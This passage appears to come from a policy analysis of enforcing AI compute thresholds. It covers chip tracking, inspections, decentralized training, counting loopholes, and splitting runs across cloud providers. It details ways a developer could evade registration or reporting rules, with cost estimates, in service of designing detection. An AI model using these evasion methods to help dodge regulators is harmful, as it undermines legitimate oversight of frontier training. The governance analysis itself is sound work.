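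According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not the building. The method also works only if the owner keeps the chip online. If a smuggler disconnects it, the regulator learns that the chip is missing but not where it is. Even so, finding out within days would be much better than finding out from an indictment two years later.

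Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, so it could work on some chips already sold if their owners cooperate. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the software runs on the customer's servers and supports three generations of chips, including the H100's. It can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the two newer generations. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than 1% of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in service in approved countries. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia plans physical checks but has announced no penalties for customers that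 refuse.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would make some form of tracking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). ZDNet Korea describes a light version that accepts some existing security practices and does not force companies to build in location tracking, but Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a committee statement that the bill requires location verification. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* says the bill requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, which may explain the difference. Inventory monitoring could mean little more than better record-keeping.

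On 3 December 2026, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package. Congress has passed the package every year for half a century, but it had not yet published or approved the final text. Even if the bill becomes law, the Commerce Department will have up to a year to write its reporting rules, and the tracking requirement will do little about chips that have already left the country.

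### Finding chips already sold

Whistleblowers can report chips of any age. Under the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, people whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10 to 30% of the fines collected. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* explains that the Commerce Department would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days and investigate credible reports within 60 days. The Senate passed the bill in 2026, but the House is not known to have voted on it. *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, a National Law Review article, lists programmes that already offer rewards for reporting some export violations.

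A reward for informants is more likely to expose a large site than a small one. If each person who knows about a secret run has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reports it is over 99% with 100 people and about 40% with ten. A reward paid out of fines also works only if the authorities can fine someone. A government running a secret military project would not pay a fine, and an informant in a non-party state might have no protection.

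Financial intelligence means looking for hidden chips through the payments for them. It can uncover old purchases because banks keep records for years. Prosecutors say, for instance, that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian companies between January and October 2024. Only two of the eight proposals include financial intelligence. Banks and governments in several countries would have to share records, and Barnett warns that the method may miss smuggled chips that have no formal paper trail. Even after identifying the buyer, investigators would still have to find the chips.

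Once inspectors have an address, they could carry out a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, whether or not its owner has declared it. Six of the proposals include such inspections. Inspectors could examine chips of any age, but they cannot visit every building, so they need leads from satellites, informants or financial records. The US agency that enforces export controls has very few staff for such work.

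Inspectors can also be fooled. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed auditors dummy servers while the real ones were on their way to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* places one audit in August 2025, months after the alleged shipments. Inspectors would be harder to deceive if they checked cryptographic proof of each chip's identity instead of reading labels, although older chips may not be able to provide it. A treaty would also have to require states to open their military sites, or at least specify what happens if they refuse. A refusal would be suspicious, but the other states would have to decide how to respond without knowing what was inside.

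## Training spread over many small sites

A developer that cannot hide one large building might divide its chips among many sites, each too small to need registration, and train a single model across them over the internet, which is a form of distributed training. Slow connections used to make this impractical, and Scher and colleagues relied partly on that limitation when they chose which clusters a state must register. Several groups have since trained fairly large models over ordinary connections, and Rahman has estimated the cost of passing the legal thresholds this way.

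### Why training normally needs fast links

In pre-training, a developer usually keeps several copies of the model on different groups of chips and gives each copy a different part of the data. After every batch of text, the groups pool their corrections to the model's parameters to keep the copies identical. Each exchange includes one correction per parameter, so it is about as large as the model itself.

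The links inside a data centre are fast enough for the exchanges that training requires, but a home connection is not. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a connection that uploads 60 megabits a second. At that speed, a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days. DeepSeek-V3's training involved about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take some 5,000 years.

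Large companies can get around this by laying their own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Regulators would have little trouble finding such sites, because even the smallest of the 23 would draw 300 megawatts. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough electricity.

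Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish runs that one organisation coordinates across its own sites from "decentralised" runs, in which volunteers contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Secret training would more likely be coordinated by one organisation, but most of the evidence about training over slow connections comes from projects that pool other people's hardware.

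### Combining updates less often

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ, and trains its own copy on its own data for H batches without contacting the others. Site i then has slightly different parameters, θᵢ, and sends the others only the total change, θ − θᵢ. The sites average these changes and calculate a new shared model:

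new θ = θ − α × average of (θ − θᵢ)

If α is 1, the new model is the average of all the copies. DiLoCo also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates. The sites then start again from the new θ. They communicate once every H batches instead of after every batch, and DiLoCo raised H to 500 with only a small loss in performance.

Later methods also shrink each message. A site can send only the largest changes, in very low precision, and add whatever it left out to its next message. Sites can also keep training while the messages travel. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by teams at Google DeepMind and Google Research, also lets a run use different types of chip and continue when some of the hardware fails.

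These savings reduce the quality of the model, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Rahman compares two copies to walkers descending parallel valleys, where both are making progress but the point halfway between them may be on the hill. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as many FLOP as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

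DiLoCo also needs enough memory at each site for a whole copy of the model. Developers can avoid this by giving each site only some of the model's layers, but the sites then have to pass intermediate results back and forth for every batch. The sites can compress those results too, with some further loss of quality.

### The runs so far

The table shows the main published training runs conducted over the internet. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and random guessing scores about 25% on it. The compute figures for Consilience and Orion-100B come from the formula C = 6ND.

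| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1% |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos, mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | about 7 × 10^20 FLOP | – |

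In the most impressive of these, Covenant-72B, at least 70 participants joined and left as they liked, with about 17 contributing to the average update (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026). A blockchain, the kind of shared ledger cryptocurrencies use, recorded and rewarded their contributions. The sites exchanged updates every 30 batches and compressed them 146-fold, which together cut the traffic more than 4,000-fold. They spent about 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds communicating. INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, needed more than eight minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

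Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B (65.6%), which Meta trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fully controlled because the models were trained on different data. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, estimates that Covenant-72B used about 160 chips, while the leading developers now train on tens or hundreds of thousands. Covenant-72B's training compute was about 1/140 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

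Later projects have reported larger models but not more training. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used about 700 times less compute, because Macrocosmos stopped the run after two days to save money. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents the run as a test of the system, which split the model among distant chips and trained about 65% as fast as the same chips would have in one building. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a model with 107 billion parameters in July 2025, but the only evidence is the company's own account. It began training the model again in public in March 2026.

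The compute used in training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. In December 2025, Epoch estimated that the biggest internet runs still used only 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs in data centres. Covenant-72B falls within that range, so it was a big improvement in quality but not in scale.

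Epoch AI thinks that collecting enough chips will be a bigger obstacle to larger runs than slow connections. A volunteer network as large as Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on the public's computers, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27. But these projects grew by advertising for participants, as Covenant AI did, and a secret run could not do that.

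### What it would cost to pass each threshold

Rahman models whether a well-funded developer could exceed a compute threshold without owning a cluster large enough to require registration. The model uses Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100-equivalents per site. Rahman assumes an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second and a regulator that is looking for the sites. The model covers only pre-training, since post-training is easier to distribute.

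The developer has about two years to finish its training run. Rahman derives this limit from a rule for the longest run worth attempting, T = 1 / (h + s + i), where h, s and i are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware performance, software efficiency and spending. When these rates are high, a developer that starts later with better technology will overtake one that started early. At the current pace, the limit is about four and a half months. Under a treaty that slowed hardware growth to 6% a year, software to 50% and spending to 3%, the sum would be about 0.49 and the limit just over two years.

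Rahman then estimates how much of the computing is wasted. Training for longer between exchanges loses 2 to 10%, and compressing the messages loses about 1%. Drift between the copies usually wastes much more, leaving 15 to 90% of the run's compute useful, depending on the number of sites and the size of the model. If the developer splits the model among sites, compressing the intermediate results causes a further loss. Rahman multiplies the FLOP performed by the fraction left after each loss to get the useful compute, then compares that with the thresholds.

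| Useful training compute | Comparison | Hardware cost | Ordinary run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (estimate) | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Llama 3.1-405B | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
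| 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-5 (estimate) | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York laws | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a strict treaty, because many companies and some individuals could afford $1.6 million, which buys only a few dozen chips. The last row requires about 75,000 H100s, about one in 13 of the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced.

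On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, about 1,600 H100s in a single hidden building could perform 10^26 FLOP in the same two years. The chips would cost around $80 million at Rahman's prices, so spreading the largest run over small sites makes it nearly 50 times as expensive. A site with 1,600 chips would draw less than two megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably. A regulator should therefore probably worry more about a few medium-sized hidden sites than about thousands of tiny ones. The small sites do have a legal advantage, because owning one is not a violation in itself, and inspectors would have to prove that it was working with the others.

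No law in force today requires companies to register clusters, so a developer trying to evade the European or Californian rules would not need small sites. The costs of $31 million and $3.8 billion would therefore apply only if governments combined today's thresholds with a registry much like the one in the draft treaty.

### Why 10^26 FLOP is worth only 2 × 10^25

The last column of the table reflects a further loss from the size of the model. For a given amount of compute, there is a best balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training text, called Chinchilla-optimal after a 2022 DeepMind model. A developer with a huge data centre can keep this balance by making the model larger as compute grows. But a small site has little memory, and splitting the model among many sites becomes increasingly inefficient.

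Rahman's cheapest run at 10^26 FLOP therefore trains a model of 180 billion parameters, less than half the size of Llama 3.1-405B. By Rahman's measure, that model receives 51 times the ideal amount of training for its size. The extra training still helps, but each additional trillion tokens helps less than the one before.

The chips perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, of which 39%, or about 10^26, is useful after the losses from distance. Because the model and data are poorly balanced, only 21% of that useful compute, about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, counts towards quality. A normal data centre could therefore train an equally good model with about a twelfth of the operations.

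This makes the most expensive runs poor value. Going from GPT-5's compute to 10^26 raises the hardware cost by nearly two-thirds, from $2.3 billion to $3.8 billion, but improves the model only as much as 10% more ordinary compute would. Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as the current best. That seems too strong, because the run that matches GPT-5's compute produces a model only as good as ordinary training would with less than a third of that compute. Rahman points out that developers sometimes overtrain small models on purpose because they are cheaper to use afterwards, so the measure undervalues moderate overtraining, but 51 times the ideal amount is far from moderate.

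Legal thresholds apply to all the operations a developer performs, however inefficiently it uses them, so a run with 10^26 useful FLOP would pass the Californian threshold when it was about 40% complete. Rahman's figures therefore overstate the cost of breaking the law as written. They are a better guide to how much useful training a secret developer would get for its money.

### How far to trust the estimates

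Nobody has attempted anything like the larger runs in the table. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but the projections go up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B gives the projections some support, since its results matched the predictions and its compression worked far better than Rahman had assumed. However, it had at most 20 contributors at a time. Each had to supply at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, equal to about 18 H100s, so the draft treaty would have required each contributor to register.

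The estimates for splitting a model among sites are particularly uncertain. Under more pessimistic assumptions about compression, the quality-adjusted compute of a very large run falls by about half. Rahman is confident that distributed training can pass the existing and proposed thresholds, but much less sure of exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

A shortage of data could be another obstacle. Rahman assumes that the developer never runs out of good text, but the largest runs would need tens of trillions of different tokens, more than developers have so far been able to collect from the open web. A secret developer would probably have to reuse some data, which would make the model worse than the table suggests.

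The two-year assumption matters more at the lower thresholds. A secret developer might want to finish sooner to reduce the risk of discovery, and Rahman argues that even a six-month run could exceed the thresholds by a wide margin. But the cheapest arrangements in the table only just reach their targets in two years, so finishing in six months would take at least four times as much hardware. At today's pace of progress, with only four and a half months available, reaching 10^25 useful FLOP would cost at least $165 million instead of $31 million.

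### Two earlier verdicts

In March 2025, Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quoted several experts who thought governments had little reason to worry. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, considered the internet too slow and unreliable for the largest runs. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argued that only about a dozen companies owned enough chips. They also thought smaller data centres would still be conspicuous, because linking them would require laying large amounts of fibre.

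Covenant-72B weakened the argument about fibre, at least for models of its size, but the argument about cost has held up better. At Rahman's estimate of $3.8 billion, a secret run at 10^26 FLOP would be too expensive for almost everyone, and buying that much hardware would be hard to hide. At 10^24 FLOP, cost is no longer a serious barrier. Whether distributed training matters therefore depends mostly on how low the compute limit is set.

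Transformer also warned that reinforcement learning might make distributed training more practical, since chips need to communicate less often when many of them are generating practice answers. Prime Intellect has since trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, using answers generated on more than 800 separate computers. Generating the answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, and it is unclear whether distributed training was the cause. The warning still matters for Scher and colleagues' proposal, which would limit post-training to 10^23 FLOP.

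Dean Ball took the opposite view in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill, in 2024. He already considered thresholds a weak basis for regulation, partly because of algorithmic progress. He thought distributed training would make things worse, since evaders could use a published threshold for each facility to work out how far to divide their work. But he was unsure whether such training would succeed, and did not know if it could cross company boundaries, work on mixed hardware or involve more than a few sites.

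Developers have since answered some of these questions. Covenant-72B was trained on hardware from many owners, and Google has shown that one run can mix types of chip. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article, reports that the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of chips, from data centre models to gaming cards. The article presents this as answering every major objection to distributed training, but the model was about a ninth the size of Covenant-72B.

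Distributed training has not made compute thresholds ineffective so far. Every known training run over the internet is below the legal thresholds, and Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how developers can use compute without reducing the amount they need. Large companies can also adopt any improvement that small ones invent, so a rule aimed at the biggest developers still covers them. Epoch AI expects a more modest effect than Ball does. It predicts that distributed projects will limit how small a model governments can regulate through large data centres.

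Volunteer networks might also be hard to shut down. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, reports that Covenant AI left the network in April 2026 after a dispute and that participants then restarted it from published code without a central operator. If a government had ordered Covenant AI to stop, participants might have restarted the network in the same way.

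### A limit on memory

Rahman's main proposal is to register clusters by memory as well as speed. Scher and colleagues' original definition was based only on the chips' computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site that uses them can stay below the limit and still hold a large model. Under the new definition, a cluster would also need registration if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

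This would cut the largest model an unregistered site could hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. A secret developer would have to overtrain a smaller model or split a larger one among several sites. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, Rahman estimates that the change would require about five times as many sites and raise the cost by roughly 50%, to about $46 million. The rule would affect few other people, since ordinary research workstations have much less memory and film-rendering machines usually use a different type of memory.

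MIRI's earlier summary, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), was more optimistic. It claims that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of training the largest models and closes the loophole. The paper, published seven weeks later, gives a lower figure of 50% and accepts that evasion would still be possible. The lower figure seems safer to use.

Even that increase would not apply to every threshold. By Rahman's figures, the cheapest arrangements for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already stay within the memory limit, so their costs would remain at $1.6 million and $3.8 billion. The limit would mainly affect runs between those sizes.

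Where the limit applies, the extra sites are probably a bigger obstacle than the extra money. A developer would have to rent more premises, buy more equipment and employ more people. If each person has a 5% chance of reporting the run, as in the previous section, going from 10 people to 50 would raise the chance of a report from about 40% to 92%. This is why Rahman recommends combining the limit with a chip registry, rewards for whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors might have to visit several suspected sites at once, because the newest training methods allow a run to continue after losing some of them.

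Rahman considers measures aimed at internet connections much less promising. If every site had only 10 megabits a second, the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP would rise from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But the average American connection downloads at 310 megabits a second, so a government would have to slow down almost everybody's connection to impose that limit. Rahman also expects monitoring internet traffic to have very little effect.

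None of these measures does much about a run of 10^24 FLOP, which needs so few sites and people that it could easily escape notice. Registering smaller clusters would make such a run harder, but would also require more individuals to register.

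## Training that stays under the threshold on paper

A developer may be able to stay under a compute threshold without hidden chips or scattered sites if the rule leaves some of its computing out of the total. Laws set thresholds in FLOP, but someone has to decide which operations count toward which model. Developers already use many techniques that get more capability out of each counted operation, usually to save money, and most are legal. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four: fine-tuning a finished model, reusing an earlier model, enlarging a model that is already trained, and using more compute for each answer.

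### What the European rules count

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) asks developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but lists exceptions.

| Compute | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and the developer's own fine-tuning | Yes |
| Writing private synthetic training data, including text the developer discards | Yes |
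| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer combined or built on | Yes |
| Writing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that serves as the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations, and experiments that only taught the staff something | No |

The developer has to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts and keep checking it afterwards. The guidelines treat everything a company does to a model after pre-training begins as part of the same model. If a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, sells it, and later continues the training with another 6 × 10^24, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the company must notify the Commission. This closes a gap that Pistillo and Villalobos found in the American executive order, which did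 not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

Erben and colleagues had recommended counting less compute than the guidelines do. They would treat most synthetic text as an ordinary dataset, because other developers could reuse it and auditors could hardly tell which model wrote it. When a developer combines several models, they would count only the largest, because they expect joining models to add few new abilities. If a developer trains ten models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP each and joins them into a "mixture of experts", which sends each token to only some of its parts, they would count 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while the guidelines add up all ten and count 5 × 10^25. They conceded that their method could let a developer hide compute, but they had no evidence that anyone was doing so.

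### One model, four totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The formula C = 6ND gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP for this run. A larger model with a trillion parameters, which the developer has never released, wrote 250 billion of the training tokens. This teacher needs about two operations per parameter to write a token, so it used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to write 2.5 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept the best tenth. Training the teacher had taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

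| What the rule counts | Total | Compared with 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to the new model's parameters | 6 × 10^24 | Under |
| The above, plus writing the text the developer kept | 6.5 × 10^24 | Under |
| The above, plus writing the text it discarded (the European rule) | 1.1 × 10^25 | Over |
| The above, plus training the teacher | 9.1 × 10^25 | Over |

The developer could fall back below the European threshold by publishing the synthetic text, because the guidelines would then not count the compute used to generate it. An honest mistake could also keep the reported total below the threshold, because the guidelines accept any estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%. The developer could report 9 × 10^24 when the true total was 1.1 × 10^25.

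### Improving a finished model

Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after extra training that used about 2% of the compute of its original training. They also calculate that one stage in the post-training of Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI adapted from Llama 3.1-405B, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. That stage raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

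No simple percentage can therefore separate important fine-tuning from trivial fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. They start from a scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Because error measurements vary by about 1%, they look for a 2% improvement, which takes 14.4% more compute. The 15% threshold marks a measurable improvement in general ability, but a developer could add a dangerous specialised skill with much less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one method has greatly improved performance on later tasks with only 0.1 to 1% of the original compute.

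The European rules are stricter for a model's original developer than for others who modify the model. Another company normally becomes the model's provider, with its own legal duties, only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the company then has to document only its changes and new training data. But if the original model posed a systemic risk, the company also takes on the full safety duties under the guidelines.

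Two companies could together use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model without either having to notify anyone. If one trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company uses another 2.9 × 10^24 to modify it, the total is 1.19 × 10^25. The second company does not normally become the provider, because it used just under a third of the original compute. The companies would have to be independent, because the guidelines attribute modifications made on the original developer's behalf to that developer.

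If the second company cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the limit is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. In the example, the limit would fall from 3 × 10^24 FLOP to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, regardless of model size. The table shows how all three rules apply to Llama 3.1-405B.

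| Rule | Limit on extra training | Share of the original compute | Tokens of extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban in the draft treaty | 10^23 FLOP | 0.3% | 41 billion |
| Counting rule proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos | 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 15% | 2.3 trillion |
| European rule for modifiers | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 33% | 5.2 trillion |

The European rule only determines who has to do the paperwork, while the draft treaty is meant to stop people from making existing models more dangerous. The treaty's limit would also interfere with ordinary work on large models. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to teach Llama 3.1-405B to follow instructions, three and a half times the limit, though the Tülu stage used only a two-hundredth of the limit. The limit is much looser for small models. A model with 10 billion parameters could train on another 1.7 trillion tokens before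 reaching it, more text than Covenant-72B saw in its entire training.

### Reusing and distilling models

A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and then train the larger model further. Pistillo and Villalobos collected experiments in which this saved 20 to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. The European guidelines count the compute used to train both the original model and the enlarged one, but do not adjust for the saving. With a saving of 50%, a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would produce a model as good as one from an ordinary run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The experiments mostly used models far smaller than today's largest, so the saving at that scale is uncertain.

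Estimates of the savings from distillation vary more widely. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it reduces compute by up to about tenfold, partly because some distilled models are around ten times smaller than their teachers. Orca, for example, learned from OpenAI's models and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But a student may perform worse than its teacher, so this comparison can exaggerate the saving. Comparing distilled models with ordinary ones that perform equally well is more informative. In one such experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. At that rate, a student trained with just under 10^25 FLOP would perform about as well as an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^25.

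The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and there is a reasonable case for this. One teacher can help train many students, so adding its compute to each of them would count the same run repeatedly. Erben and colleagues also see no reliable way to work out how much of a student's ability came from its teacher. If the teacher is on the European market, its developer already has duties for it.

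A teacher that never goes on sale, which Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model, leaves a more serious gap. The AI Act does not cover models used only for research and development before they reach the market. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others. A developer could argue that a model which only writes training data does not meet that test. A regulator could disagree, but would first have to know that the teacher existed.

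Pistillo and Villalobos propose either regulating any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or dividing the threshold by the compute that reuse saves, which would lower the European threshold to 10^24 FLOP for distilled models. The first seems more practical because the regulator would not need to know the exact saving. The second would also treat distillation differently from better data or a better training method, although all three reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

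### Disputes over copying competitors' models

A developer can distil somebody else's model by using it as a customer and training on its answers. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models, which its terms of service forbid, but did not publish the evidence. It repeated the accusation in February 2026 in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

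Less distillation has been documented than alleged. DeepSeek has described how it distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It has denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's answers, although it acknowledged that its web data contained some text written by OpenAI's models. Anthropic's figures come from its own account records, which outsiders cannot check. Even if the figures are right, they do not show how much the answers improved anyone's model.

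Even if these accusations are true, copying on this scale would barely count toward compute limits. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, training a model the size of Llama 3.1-405B on all of them would take about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.4% of the European threshold and less than half the post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. The European rules would also count the compute that the competitor's model used to write the answers, but the developer could only guess the amount, because competitors rarely reveal the size of their models. Companies that want to prevent copying have to rely on detecting suspicious accounts and limiting access.

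### Spending more compute on each answer

A model can often do better if it produces many answers and chooses the best, or works through a problem at greater length. The European threshold doesn't count compute used to answer customers' questions, and neither did the American executive order. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than usual on an answer can improve performance about as much as using 100 times more compute in training. Beyond that, the benefit levels off for most tasks, but in mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to a million times more compute on an answer can match 1,000 to 10,000 times more in training.

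On these figures, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26. A 1,000-token answer from the smaller model normally takes about 10^14 FLOP, or a tenth of a second on an H100 at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. With 1,000 times more compute, it would take 100 seconds. A company giving a million such answers a day would need almost 1,200 H100s running constantly, so this would be an expensive way to run a popular service. But a developer with a few hundred important questions could easily afford it.

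The estimates come from experiments on particular tests, published between 2022 and 2024, so they may not apply to everything a model does. Choosing the best of many answers works well only when the answers are easy to check, for example by running a program to see whether it works.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest converting the extra compute into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. This would be hard to enforce. They point out that hundreds of models were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and a user can ask a downloaded model the same question 1,000 times without the developer's knowledge. Erben and colleagues consider this kind of compute outside the scope of a threshold for developers.

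They would, however, count the compute a model uses to produce answers during its own training. For AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained by having it play against itself, choosing moves took more than 99% of the training compute. The program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it.

### Splitting a run among cloud companies

A developer could divide a training run among several cloud companies or accounts so that no single job is large enough to report. Researchers call this structuring, a word investigators use for a similar practice in banking. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and some customers split a larger sum into smaller deposits to avoid this.

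Splitting a training run does not change its total under the European guidelines, because they count compute toward the model wherever the developer used it. Splitting does matter if a regulator relies on cloud companies to discover large runs, as Erben and colleagues suggest. The 2023 executive order required American cloud companies to identify and report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. Under this kind of reporting, a developer could divide a run among several companies, stay below each one's reporting level and not tell the regulator.

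*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) considers three forms of structuring. A developer can split a run into parts and do them one after another, passing the half-trained model along, do the parts at the same time and exchange updates, or disguise training as other work. Seferis and Fist propose that each cloud company record every job's number of operations, operations per second, and speed of the links between machines. A job would count as possible training if it exceeded a limit on any of these. If the legal threshold were 10^26 operations, the limit on operations could be 10^24, so that the system would also detect the parts of a divided run.

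The system would then add up each customer's suspicious jobs if they ran in sequence or exchanged a lot of data. Inspectors would investigate if the combined jobs passed the legal threshold or ran fast enough to train a leading model within three to four years. Cloud companies would also have to verify each customer's identity and share reports of large jobs with one another or with a central regulator, using codes instead of customers' names. They would not have to reveal the customer's code or data.

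Seferis and Fist did not test the system on any data and give no accuracy figure. They argue from assumptions, including that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs and that a developer will not wait more than about 18 months. Their strongest argument is that a developer can disguise a job by adding fake activity but cannot reduce the operations it needs. This is true of the total number of operations, but the classifier experiments described earlier suggest that training is harder to recognise when a developer is determined to hide it.

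There could be many false alarms. A group of 1,000 H100s answering customers' questions would pass 10^24 operations in about 12 days. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because they expect few customers to be this large. But the world's 20 million AI chips, at the speed of an H100, could complete about 1,700 jobs of that size every day. Inspectors would need a quick way to rule out legitimate jobs.

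The system also has to recognise that two accounts belong to the same customer. Identifying customers by codes instead of names would make this harder unless every cloud company used the same code for the same owner. A developer could still use front companies, as chip smugglers have done. Erben and colleagues add that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so European regulators would need help from other governments.

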